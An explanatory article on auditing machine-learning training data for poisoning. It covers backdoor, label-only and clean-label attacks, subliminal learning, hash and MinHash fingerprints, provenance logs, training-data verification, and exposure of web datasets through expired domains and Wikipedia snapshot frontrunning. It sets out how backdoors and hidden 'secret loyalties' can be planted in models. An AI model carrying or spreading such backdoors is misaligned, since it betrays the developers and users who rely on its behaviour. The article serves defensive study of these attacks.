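# Auditing Risky Parts of Training Data with Statistical Fingerprints and Label Checks

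## What it means to audit training data for tampering

Auditing training data for tampering means checking a machine-learning model's training examples for any that somebody has added, changed or relabelled to alter the model's behaviour. Security researchers call such tampering "poisoning". It is one threat to an AI system's integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, define as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise the system's behaviour.

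Few developers collect all their own data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares shared datasets to a public well because an attacker who quietly changes a small part of one can affect every system that uses it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists several real-world cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, including a campaign in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead the Gmail spam filter. The filter kept learning from incoming email, so outsiders could easily influence what it learned. Most evidence about poisoning, though, comes from experiments in which researchers altered the data themselves.

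### How a model learns from examples and labels

A programmer who writes ordinary software spells out its rules. A model's behaviour comes instead from a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training algorithm adjusts until the model's outputs fit the examples. In supervised learning each example is a pair: some content $x$, such as a photograph, and a label $y$, the answer that the training process treats as right, such as "truck". A loss function $L$ measures how badly the model's output fits the label, and training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

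$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

Nothing in this formula refers to the truth. A label counts as right because it is in the file.

The most common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label, so the loss is about 0.1 for a label with probability 0.9 and about 4.6 for a label with probability 0.01. The algorithm processes the data in small random batches and adjusts the parameters slightly after each. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the examples on which the model does badly affect these adjustments most. An example that contradicts its neighbours therefore has more influence than its share of the data would suggest.

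Even so, a few trucks labeled "deer" would normally have little effect among thousands labeled correctly. A backdoor gets around this by tying the attacker's chosen answer to a trigger, a pattern that ordinary examples hardly ever contain, so almost nothing else in the data counteracts it. Because the trigger is rare, users also seldom set off the backdoor by accident, which helps keep it hidden. The attacker can then succeed by altering only a tiny fraction of the data. Banerjee and Aarne cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) for the finding that about 250 documents can be enough.

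Most of the text used to train a language model has no human-written labels. In self-supervised learning, the algorithm hides part of a passage and treats the hidden part as the right answer. The label is therefore more of the same text, so an auditor has little to compare it with. Later stages of training use separate labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two kinds that an attacker could flip: class tags, such as "positive" for a film review, and preference labels, which record which of two responses a person liked better.

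### The main kinds of poisoning

The oldest kind of backdoor poisoning pairs a trigger with a wrong label. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained traffic-sign detectors on data that included stop signs mislabeled as speed-limit signs. Each mislabeled sign carried a trigger, which was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. The detectors classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On unmarked signs, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data, so a buyer who tested them on ordinary pictures would have had little reason to suspect tampering. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

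A label-only attack changes labels and leaves the content alone. For example, a paid annotator might label an untouched photograph of a truck "deer", and an auditor who inspected only the photographs would find nothing wrong with them. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that a carefully chosen set of such labels can plant a backdoor even though the trigger appears in no training image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, changing 1,000 labels (2%) made the trigger work 99.4% of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

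In a clean-label attack, every label is correct for its content as a human would judge it. For example, a picture of a bird is labelled "bird" but has a small pattern in the corner and a slight distortion that few people would question. The distortion makes the bird harder for the model to recognise, so the model learns to rely on the pattern. When Turner and colleagues added the pattern to undistorted pictures of the right class, the attack mostly failed because the model could recognise the bird without the pattern. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class passed 50% attack success. NIST defines clean-label poisoning by the attacker's access, as control over the examples but not their labels. The human-judgement definition is more useful for an auditor, who can see the content and labels. *SAGE* (2026) observes that these attacks survive inspections that would expose a flipped label at once.

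Training data can look ordinary and still have a hidden effect on a model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a case in which a language model with a preference for some animal writes lists of numbers. A second model that starts out identical to the first can acquire the preference by training on those lists, even though a person reading them would see no reference to the animal. Banerjee and Aarne note that this works only if both models derive from the same base model, which limits who could exploit it. But there may be a less restricted way to produce such effects. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, detected similar effects in selected subsets of real preference data. These effects came from the choice of examples, so an auditor could read every record without finding an altered one.

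Poisoning can also work without triggers. Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything, and NIST considers these attacks usually detectable from ordinary performance measures. Others want the model to give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs, which those measures probably won't reveal.

### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor can use dataset fingerprints to check whether the data has changed since it was recorded. A fingerprint is a compact summary of the data, and the auditor compares today's fingerprint with a stored one. The best-known example is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that in practice comes out different if even one character changes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend re-hashing the data periodically and logging every filter and transformation the developer applies, so that the log explains any authorised change. Comparing fingerprints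 can't reveal tampering that happened before the first one was stored. If an attacker altered a web page before the developer copied it, the stored fingerprint is of the altered version, and every later comparison will match.

An auditor can also check, without any earlier record, whether some group of examples looks unlike the rest. This check looks for statistical traces, which are patterns that altered examples share and ordinary ones lack. The auditor usually turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together, and then searches for outliers or a separate cluster. NIST reports that such methods do better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Ordinary collections also contain many odd groups, such as product listings or text in a rare dialect, so an unusual group is not necessarily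 harmful.

The auditor can also validate labels by checking whether they fit the content. This can mean comparing a label with the labels of similar examples, or with the judgment of an independent model or person. Turner and colleagues used a classifier trained on 1,024 images that they knew to be clean. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which the auditor has the images and their labels but no trusted subset and no sign that an attack took place. In both cases, the check can catch wrong labels with or without a trigger. Clean-label attacks pass by definition if the check judges labels as a human would. The number lists also pass because they contain no wrong labels.

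### Errors and tampering

None of these checks shows who altered the data or why. Unlike an error, tampering is a deliberate attempt to steer the model. But if a tired annotator and a bribed one both label the same picture of a truck "deer", their records will be identical. Jha and colleagues base their scenario on this problem, reasoning that crowd-sourced labels are so noisy that colluding workers could mislabel a dataset without being noticed.

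Tampered data also need not contain errors. A clean-label attack contains no mislabeled examples, and a malicious selection from real data may contain no false statements. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* points out that the same process can produce hidden effects by accident or serve as an attack. NIST reports a theoretical result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. For example, if most photographs of cows in a dataset show grass, a model may learn to associate grass with cows, and the statistics alone would not show whether somebody arranged this.

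To establish intent, investigators need evidence from outside the examples, such as access logs, the history of a web page or the account that submitted a batch of labels. The developer may not need to wait for that evidence, because a batch of wrong labels can be worth removing whatever its origin.

### How to score a check

Researchers usually score a check by altering some examples themselves and counting how many it finds. Turner and colleagues altered 100 of 50,000 training images, giving them triggers and mostly wrong labels, and ranked all 50,000 by how badly each label fitted the prediction of their trusted classifier. The 300 most suspicious images included about 20 of the altered ones. Treating those 300 as flags gives three measures:

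| Measure | What it counts | In this experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of altered examples that the check flags | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 20 of 300, or about 7% |
| False-positive rate | Share of ordinary examples that the check flags | 280 of 49,900, or about 0.6% |

Because altered examples are so rare, the same 280 mistaken flags seem negligible in the last row and burdensome in the row above it. The check still helped. A random draw of 300 images would contain 0.6 altered ones on average, so the ranking improved the auditor's odds more than thirtyfold, although it left 80 altered images in place.

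All three measures depend on where the auditor stops flagging. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises the whole ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen altered example scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. Suppose two altered examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The altered example scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A high AUROC can still mislead an auditor who has time to check only the top few hundred examples, because it may reflect good ordering further down the ranking.

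Attack success rate concerns the trained model rather than the check. Turner and colleagues define it as the probability that the model $f$ outputs the attacker's target label once the trigger, written as a transformation $T$, is on an input that belongs to some other class:

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

Other researchers count only inputs from one source class, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Dey and Islam count this way, using 1,000 test images per source class, and correct for the classes that even a model trained on clean labels confuses. With the trigger present, such a model classified about 61 of 1,000 dog images as cats but only 1 of 1,000 truck images as deer. An attack success rate of 6% would therefore be no sign of a backdoor for dogs classified as cats, but a strong sign of one for trucks classified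 as deer.

Ordinary test accuracy cannot replace this measure, as *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) also points out, because a backdoor barely affects inputs without the trigger. A good detection score cannot replace it either, because the examples that a check misses may be the ones that matter most to the backdoor. Dey and Islam compared their own label check with an established one, Confident Learning, which had the higher AUROC on two of four pairs of classes. After retraining, however, the attack success rate was more than twice as high with Confident Learning as with their check.

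### A collection of one billion documents

A determined team could look through fifty thousand photographs, but the text collections used to train language models are too large for that. To see what the measures mean at that scale, suppose a developer holds one billion documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, and somebody has altered 250 of them. An auditor who cannot examine everything closely selects a high-risk subset of one million documents, either because outsiders could have altered them or because errors in them would do the most harm.

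The auditor does not know that the number is 250, or that any tampering has occurred. The subset may also miss some or all of the altered documents, depending on how well the auditor chose it.

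## Dataset fingerprints and the changes they can register

Suppose the developer in the last example fingerprinted all one billion documents on the day they arrived, and somebody replaced 250 of them a month later. Whether a second fingerprint differs from the first depends on how much of the data the fingerprint preserves. A cryptographic hash depends on every character, while a table of averages can stay almost the same when thousands of documents change.

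### Cryptographic hashes and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash has the same length however long the file is. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. So if the developer hashes the whole collection as one file, replacing the 250 documents changes the hash.

A single hash for the whole collection shows only that something has changed. To find out where, the auditor can use a Merkle tree, which hashes the documents separately and then hashes those hashes in pairs. Take four documents, $d_1$ to $d_4$, and write $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining two strings end to end:

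$$h_i = H(d_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \qquad r = H(h_{12} \| h_{34})$$

The top hash $r$ is the root. If somebody edits $d_3$, then $h_3$, $h_{34}$ and $r$ all change. The auditor compares the new tree with the stored one from the top down. The roots differ, so the auditor checks the next level. $h_{12}$ matches, so $d_1$ and $d_2$ are unchanged, but $h_{34}$ differs. Below $h_{34}$, only $h_3$ differs, so $d_3$ is the changed document.

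A tree over a billion documents has about 30 levels below the root. Tracing all 250 replacements would take at most about 15,000 comparisons if the developer stored the whole tree. An auditor who has only the old root can tell that the collection changed, but not where.

The tree also lets a developer prove that one document belongs to a collection without handing over the rest. As *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, the proof consists of the document's hash and one neighbouring hash from each level. The neighbours for $d_3$ are $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. In a collection of a billion documents, each document has about 30 such neighbours, which take up less than a kilobyte.

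Harmless changes also alter a hash. A stray space or a re-saved image produces a mismatch, and such mismatches are common in collections of web images. A match is much more informative because it proves, for practical purposes, that the data are identical to what the developer recorded. It does not prove that the data were clean when the developer recorded them.

### Perceptual hashes

For images, an auditor may want a fingerprint that ignores small differences. When a website shrinks or recompresses its photographs, most of the bytes in each file change, and so does the file's cryptographic hash. A perceptual hash summarises how the picture looks. One simple version shrinks the image to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour to the right, which gives eight bits per row and 64 in all. Two copies of the same photograph usually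 differ in a few bits, and unrelated photographs in roughly half. The auditor picks a cut-off, perhaps ten bits, and treats images that differ in fewer bits as near-copies.

A hash that changes little under compression will also change little when someone adds a small trigger. The yellow square that Gu and colleagues put on stop signs might cover less than one cell of the grid, in which case the marked picture and the original would have nearly the same perceptual hash. If the perceptual hashes match and the cryptographic ones don't, the auditor can rule out that the site now serves a completely different picture, but still cannot tell a routine re-save from a small deliberate alteration. The comparison doesn't check the label, because the hashes cover only the image.

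### MinHash sketches

Sometimes the question is how much two collections overlap, for instance whether a supplier's "new" dataset is mostly last year's. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Calculating $J$ exactly takes both complete lists. MinHash estimates it from two short sketches. The auditor applies a hash function to every item in a set and keeps only the smallest value. When the auditor considers the two sets together, every item has the same chance of producing the smallest value, and the two minimums agree exactly when the item that produces it is in both sets. They therefore agree with probability $J$. The auditor repeats this with $k$ different hash functions, and the share of agreements is the estimate. Its standard error is the one for $k$ tosses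 of a biased coin:

$$\sqrt{\frac{J(1-J)}{k}}$$

*Datasig*, a prototype that the security company Trail of Bits released in May 2025, applies this method to whole datasets. It hashes each image or text sample to put the data in a standard form, then reduces the set of hashes to a MinHash sketch. Two organisations can compare sketches without showing each other their data. The company used 400 values per sketch and gives an error margin of about 5%. This agrees with the formula, which gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points at $J = 0.5$, because an estimate usually falls within two standard errors.

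Its test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The last column below is derived from the estimates.

| Sets compared | True similarity | Estimate | Agreeing values out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set with itself | 100% | 100% | 400 |
| Training set with half of itself | 50% | 52.5% | 210 |
| Training set with test set | 0% | 0% | 0 |
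| Both sets merged, with test set | 14.28% | 13% | 52 |

The estimates are good, but apart from the comparison of a set with itself, every pair in the test differs by half or more. Poisoning changes far less. If somebody replaces 250 of a billion documents, 999,999,750 are in both versions and 1,000,000,250 are in at least one, so

$$J = \frac{999{,}999{,}750}{1{,}000{,}000{,}250} \approx 1 - 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

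Identical sets always give identical sketches, so a single disagreement would prove that the collection had changed. But each value has only 5 chances in 10 million of disagreeing. The probability that a sketch of $k$ values shows any difference at all is

$$1 - J^k \approx 1 - e^{-5 \times 10^{-7} k}$$

With 400 values, the chance that the sketch changes is about 1 in 5,000. To raise it to 95%, the auditor needs $k = \ln 20 / (5 \times 10^{-7})$, or about 6 million values, which would take up 48 megabytes at eight bytes each. A 32-byte cryptographic hash would change with any replacement. The 95% also holds only if the attacker did not choose the documents with the sketch in mind. An attacker who knew the hash functions could test replacements in advance and use only those that left the sketch unchanged, so the auditor would have to keep the functions secret.

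The method detects changes better in small collections. If someone changed 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, a sketch of 400 values would have about a 74% chance of showing a difference. But the estimated similarity would probably still be above 99%, so an auditor who allowed a 5% margin of error would accept the altered dataset as a match.

Trail of Bits also suggests using the fingerprints to detect models trained on compromised data. This is plausible when investigators already know that a whole dataset is bad and want to find out who used it, but much less plausible when someone has altered only a few hundred records in a dataset that everyone still trusts.

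### Summaries of the distribution

Many developers download a new crawl of the web every few months. The new files differ from the old ones almost everywhere, so a hash mismatch is certain and therefore uninformative. The auditor can instead check whether the new data resemble the old overall.

The simplest summary counts how often each token or label occurs. Counts ignore position, so an attacker who relabels 500 trucks as deer and 500 deer as trucks leaves the label counts unchanged. Token counts are good at revealing new words. If each of the 250 documents contains a made-up trigger word ten times, its count goes from 0 to 2,500, and an auditor who reads through the new words will find it among the product names and misspellings. A common word is harder to detect as a trigger. A word that occurs once in every million tokens already appears about a million times in the developer's trillion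 tokens, so 2,500 more is a rise of 0.25%. Chance alone would move the count by about 1,000 between crawls if occurrences were independent, and by more in real text, where words cluster in particular documents.

Embeddings allow a summary of meaning instead of spelling. The auditor records the mean of all the embeddings and their covariance, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. If somebody replaces $m$ of $n$ documents, the mean moves by

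$$\Delta\mu = \frac{m}{n}\left(\bar{z}_{\text{new}} - \bar{z}_{\text{old}}\right)$$

where $\bar{z}_{\text{new}}$ and $\bar{z}_{\text{old}}$ are the average embeddings of the replacements and of the documents they replaced. Suppose the 250 replacements lie ten standard deviations from ordinary documents in some direction, which would make them a glaring cluster on a plot. The mean of the full billion still moves by only 0.0000025 standard deviations. Two random samples of a billion documents from the same source would typically differ by about eighteen times as much.

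The auditor is more likely to detect the replacements in a smaller subset. If all 250 are among the one million documents in the high-risk subset, the mean moves by 0.0025 standard deviations, compared with a typical random difference of 0.0014. The covariance is more sensitive because it squares distances, which gives distant points more weight. The variance in the direction of the cluster rises by about 2.5%, roughly twelve times the random variation for bell-shaped data. Across the full billion documents, the change in variance would be too small to distinguish from random variation. These figures are a best case, since they assume that the subset caught every altered document and that the auditor knew which direction to look in.

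A two-sample test turns such comparisons into probabilities. In a permutation test, the auditor measures the difference between two samples, then pools the records and repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups. If the random groups rarely differ by as much as the original samples did, the samples probably come from different distributions. Two real crawls nearly always do, because the web changes between them. A test that finds no difference also doesn't rule out 250 replacements.

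*AI Data Security* (2025) treats slow change in a system's inputs and performance as probable drift, and abrupt change as more likely the work of an attacker. The NSA wrote this guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The distinction may well help against crude attacks, but a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance alone would produce neither slow nor abrupt change.

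### Signatures and records that nobody can quietly rewrite

A stored hash gives no protection if whoever alters the data can also replace the hash. Digital signatures address this problem because only someone with the private key can sign an altered version, while anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An append-only log adds further protection because rewriting an old entry changes a Merkle root that other people already hold. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) applies this to training logs and publishes the root on a blockchain.

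Developers also change data for good reasons, such as filtering, cropping and tokenising it. Each change produces new files with new hashes, so a record of the original download soon stops matching the files in use. *Atlas* (2025) proposes signed records of each dataset and each transformation, kept in an append-only Merkle tree. It places the root of one pipeline's tree inside the tree of the next, so an auditor can follow the data from one stage to another.

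The 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners makes much of this official advice. It recommends that developers hash data in storage and in transit, and sign each dataset when it arrives, using signatures that should withstand future quantum computers. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision, and an append-only ledger should record it. Before a training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. The agencies admit that this advice is hard to apply to web crawls, because there is no original curated version to hash. They advise organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data to avoid it for now.

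Changing only an example's label doesn't change the hash of its content, so the record has to cover the label too. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) proposes signing each pair of content and label together. If anyone later alters the content or the label, the signature no longer validates, and the developer can return to an earlier version that did. The paper notes that an attacker can still tamper with the content before it reaches the labellers, who then label it correctly, or get hired as a labeller and sign wrong labels. Having several people label each example makes the second attack harder but does nothing against the first, which amounts to a clean-label attack.

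*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) builds a similar check into a Merkle tree and measures an attack the check is meant to stop. The data were about 9,600 recordings of vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, of which about 260 were trucks. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars made the trained model classify 95.7% of unaltered test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this attack because trucks make up only 2.7% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower it by at most about 2.7 percentage points. In the proposed defence, each hash at the bottom of the tree covers a recording, its extracted features and its label. Changing even one label therefore changes the root hash, which prevents training from starting.

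Dahme, a partner at a venture-capital fund, concludes that cryptographic controls of this kind are the only reliable defence, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. It used one small model, and the 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training data. Dahme acknowledges that simply checking accuracy for each class would have exposed the attack. The possible attackers in the paper also include a compromised labelling company, whose wrong labels would already be in the data when the developer built the tree.

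The most ambitious proposal is to track all training data in a tamper-proof way, so that nobody can slip in examples that filters never see. This is part of the preferred plan in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation describes as a rough note. The note considers attackers who want to give a very capable future model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden aim of advancing some person's interests. The developer could also keep the data and consult it when testing the finished model. Forethought expects the attacker to be in a much stronger position without such tracking, because the defenders would have to find the hidden behaviour from the model alone.

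Complete records would not rule out an attack. An attacker with access to a half-trained model might produce innocent-looking examples designed to push that particular model in a chosen direction, and these would be recorded like any others. The note therefore suggests extra caution with data generated partway through training. Tracking also takes time to build, which is one reason the note gives for studying now whether defenders can manage without it.

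### Testing whether a declared dataset matches a trained model

Everything so far concerns the files a developer shows, and an outsider may doubt that the developer trained on them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to test whether it did in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their scheme, the trainer gives a trusted verifier a transcript containing the dataset, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. The verifier then looks for signs that the checkpoints did not come from training on this dataset in the declared order.

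The scheme ties the training run to a hash of the data. Training normally starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, and a number called a seed determines both. Here the trainer must calculate the seed $s$ from the dataset itself:

$$s = H\left(H(d_1) \| H(d_2) \| \cdots \| H(d_a) \| s_{\text{rand}}\right)$$

The last term is a random number that the trainer picks, which allows several experiments on the same data. Changing one bit of one document gives a new seed and therefore an unrelated data order. A dishonest trainer therefore can't construct a false dataset after training to fit the result, because that dataset would imply a different order from the one that left traces in the checkpoints.

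The marks come from memorisation. Language models do slightly better on text they have just seen than on similar text they have not. For a document $d$ and checkpoint $W$, the researchers measure this as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the declared order is true, $M$ should jump at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on $d$. The verifier samples documents from each stretch of training and counts those for which $M$ jumps by more than the median amount. The count should be about half of the sample if the declared order is false, and noticeably more if it is true. The researchers found this pattern in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model they trained themselves and in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, where it was clearer in larger models. The pattern was weaker near the end of training.

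The verifier can check suspicious stretches with a slower test, which repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the result with the declared one, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. Doing this for the whole run would take as much computation as the original training. The memorisation tests need only a 1% sample of the documents, with four loss calculations for each. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training update, so these tests take $4 \times 0.01 / 3$, or about 1.3%, of the computation used for training. Any retraining adds to this.

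Choi and colleagues tried the tests on several kinds of false transcript. When they spliced two training runs together, the parameters jumped abruptly at the join and the model showed no memorisation of the earlier documents. When they faked intermediate checkpoints by averaging real ones, the memorisation pattern disappeared. They could also detect a trainer who skipped some of the declared data, because skipped documents behave like held-out text. Even skipping 5% of the data produced a consistent difference across 20 runs.

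Undeclared additions were harder to detect. The memorisation test missed them because the verifier cannot test documents it doesn't have. The researchers added undeclared data to one stretch of training, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% computer code. Both additions moved the parameters unusually far in that stretch, and retraining it then confirmed the discrepancy. The researchers say the method misses small additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

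In the running example, the 250 poisoned documents contain about 250,000 tokens. The GPT-2 model processed 491,520 tokens at each of its 18,000 steps, so the poison would fill about half of one step. The smallest addition in the experiments was roughly a hundred times larger. If the trainer declared the 250 documents along with the rest, the transcript would be truthful and would pass, though the verifier would at least have the right dataset to examine.

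Later methods repeat more of the training. In *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), an auditor redoes each step as soon as the trainer finishes it, but updates only the model's last layer or layers. This takes about 30% as much computation as training. The tests used models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and batches with at least 10% poisoned examples. A single poisoned document would make up about 0.2% of one of the GPT-2 batches, so the tests don't show whether the method would detect it.

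*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a company pays a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider commits to its checkpoints with a Merkle tree before learning which training intervals the auditors will check. The auditors then rerun a random selection of these intervals and compare gradients, the calculated directions in which the parameters should move. The method caught every attack in the evaluation and added 14.3% to the computation. An adaptive attack got past each of three earlier methods, including that of Choi and colleagues, in at least one setting. However, the new method verifies only that the provider followed the customer's instructions, which include the dataset, so poisoned data that the customer supplied would pass the audit.

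All of these methods need the trainer's cooperation and a dataset that is fixed in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that this excludes reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data as it trains. It suggests an alternative called membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given document was in its training data. These estimates are error-prone for single documents, so Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, test a whole set of candidates at once and limit the share of false identifications among those they select. They calibrate the test on documents the model is known not to have seen. An auditor could use this to check whether a model trained on a batch of suspect documents, but not to find the 250 replacements without already having copies of them.

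## Where real web collections can be altered, and which parts auditors examine

Web pages can change before anyone fingerprints them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of several widely used collections an outsider could have altered before that point, but did not poison any themselves. They studied datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, where each user has to download the pages again, and the copies of Wikipedia on which many developers train.

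### Domains that anyone can buy

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses that point to images. LAION-5B, from the non-profit organisation LAION, lists more than five billion image addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and sharing them would raise privacy and copyright problems, so users download them from the original websites. Whoever controls a website at download time can therefore choose which image the user gets.

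An outsider can gain that control without breaking into anything, by buying domain names that their owners have stopped paying for. In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then calculated how much of each dataset someone could control by spending 1,000 dollars on the expired domains that registrars had for sale, buying those with the most images per dollar first. The last column below multiplies their percentages, which are lower bounds, by the size of each dataset.

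| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share for 1,000 dollars | Images for 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | about 190 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | about 4,400 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 747,000 |
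| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | about 232,000 |

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, so the same money tends to buy a larger share of them, though it buys far more images in the big recent ones. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, would have cost less than 60 dollars a year. Even a new dataset can be exposed. On the day COYO-700M came out, 1,000 dollars would already have bought 0.1% of it, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the earliest domains had since expired.

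The new owner of a domain can replace the picture but not the caption, which stays fixed in the published list. To test how much this limits an attacker, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, using only images that an attacker could have gained control of for $1,000 in total, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The replacements made up only 0.00025% of the data. Attacks meant to make the model misclassify a particular picture succeeded 60% of the time, and those meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture succeeded more than 90% of the time. The new pictures did not have to fit their old captions, so checking captions against images might have caught some of them.

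This attack reaches only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged who requested images from them, answering every request with an error message. They received about 15 million requests a month, many of which had nothing to do with the datasets. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on the six domains, including some on each domain. At least half of the visitor's requests to those domains also had to be for these addresses. Even by this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads over six months.

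The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack. A changed image is weak evidence by itself, because by August 2022 about 45% of the images in LAION-400M, or 183 million, differed measurably from the originals. The researchers therefore searched for domains that had both changed owner and begun serving different images. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none among the few thousand LAION-400M domains they inspected, which included the 700 with the most altered images. That makes a large attack on LAION-400M unlikely. But 4.2 million domains hosted at least one changed image, so the inspection could easily have missed an attacker who replaced a few hundred pictures.

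### Why hash checks reject good images

Publishing a cryptographic hash of every image with the list of addresses lets users discard any picture that has changed, but this can mean discarding most of the images. Carlini and colleagues tested the check on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the available images, many of them probably just resized or recompressed. A perceptual hash would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture with the same perceptual hash as the one it replaces.

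After the researchers warned the datasets' maintainers, six datasets, including four from LAION, began to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images. LAION computed its hashes only in early 2023, after publishing the list, so they cannot be used to detect images replaced before then. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, still came without hashes.

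### Edits just before a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages and publishes complete snapshots instead, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot copies an article before they do, the bad text stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "frontrunning". They found the copying schedule regular enough to predict, to within about half an hour, when most articles would be copied.

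From 18 months of edit records, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have placed text in 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles before a volunteer removed it. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions are often more exposed because their snapshots take less time and follow a steadier schedule. The estimates assume that an attacker can edit a vast number of articles, but Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive addresses. The researchers accept that these limits would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%. But a backdoor might need only a few hundred documents, so the limits may not prevent one.

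Wikipedia could make the schedule unpredictable by copying articles in random order. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. The researchers estimate that moderators would remove 90% of malicious edits during a one-day wait, compared with 50% during a five-minute wait. Neither measure helps against an edit that looks correct to the moderators.

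### Comments and advertisements

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public collection for training language models. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. An attacker who wants text on many of those pages could post comments on them or buy advertising space. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of this text would last until training. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

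$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{captured})$$

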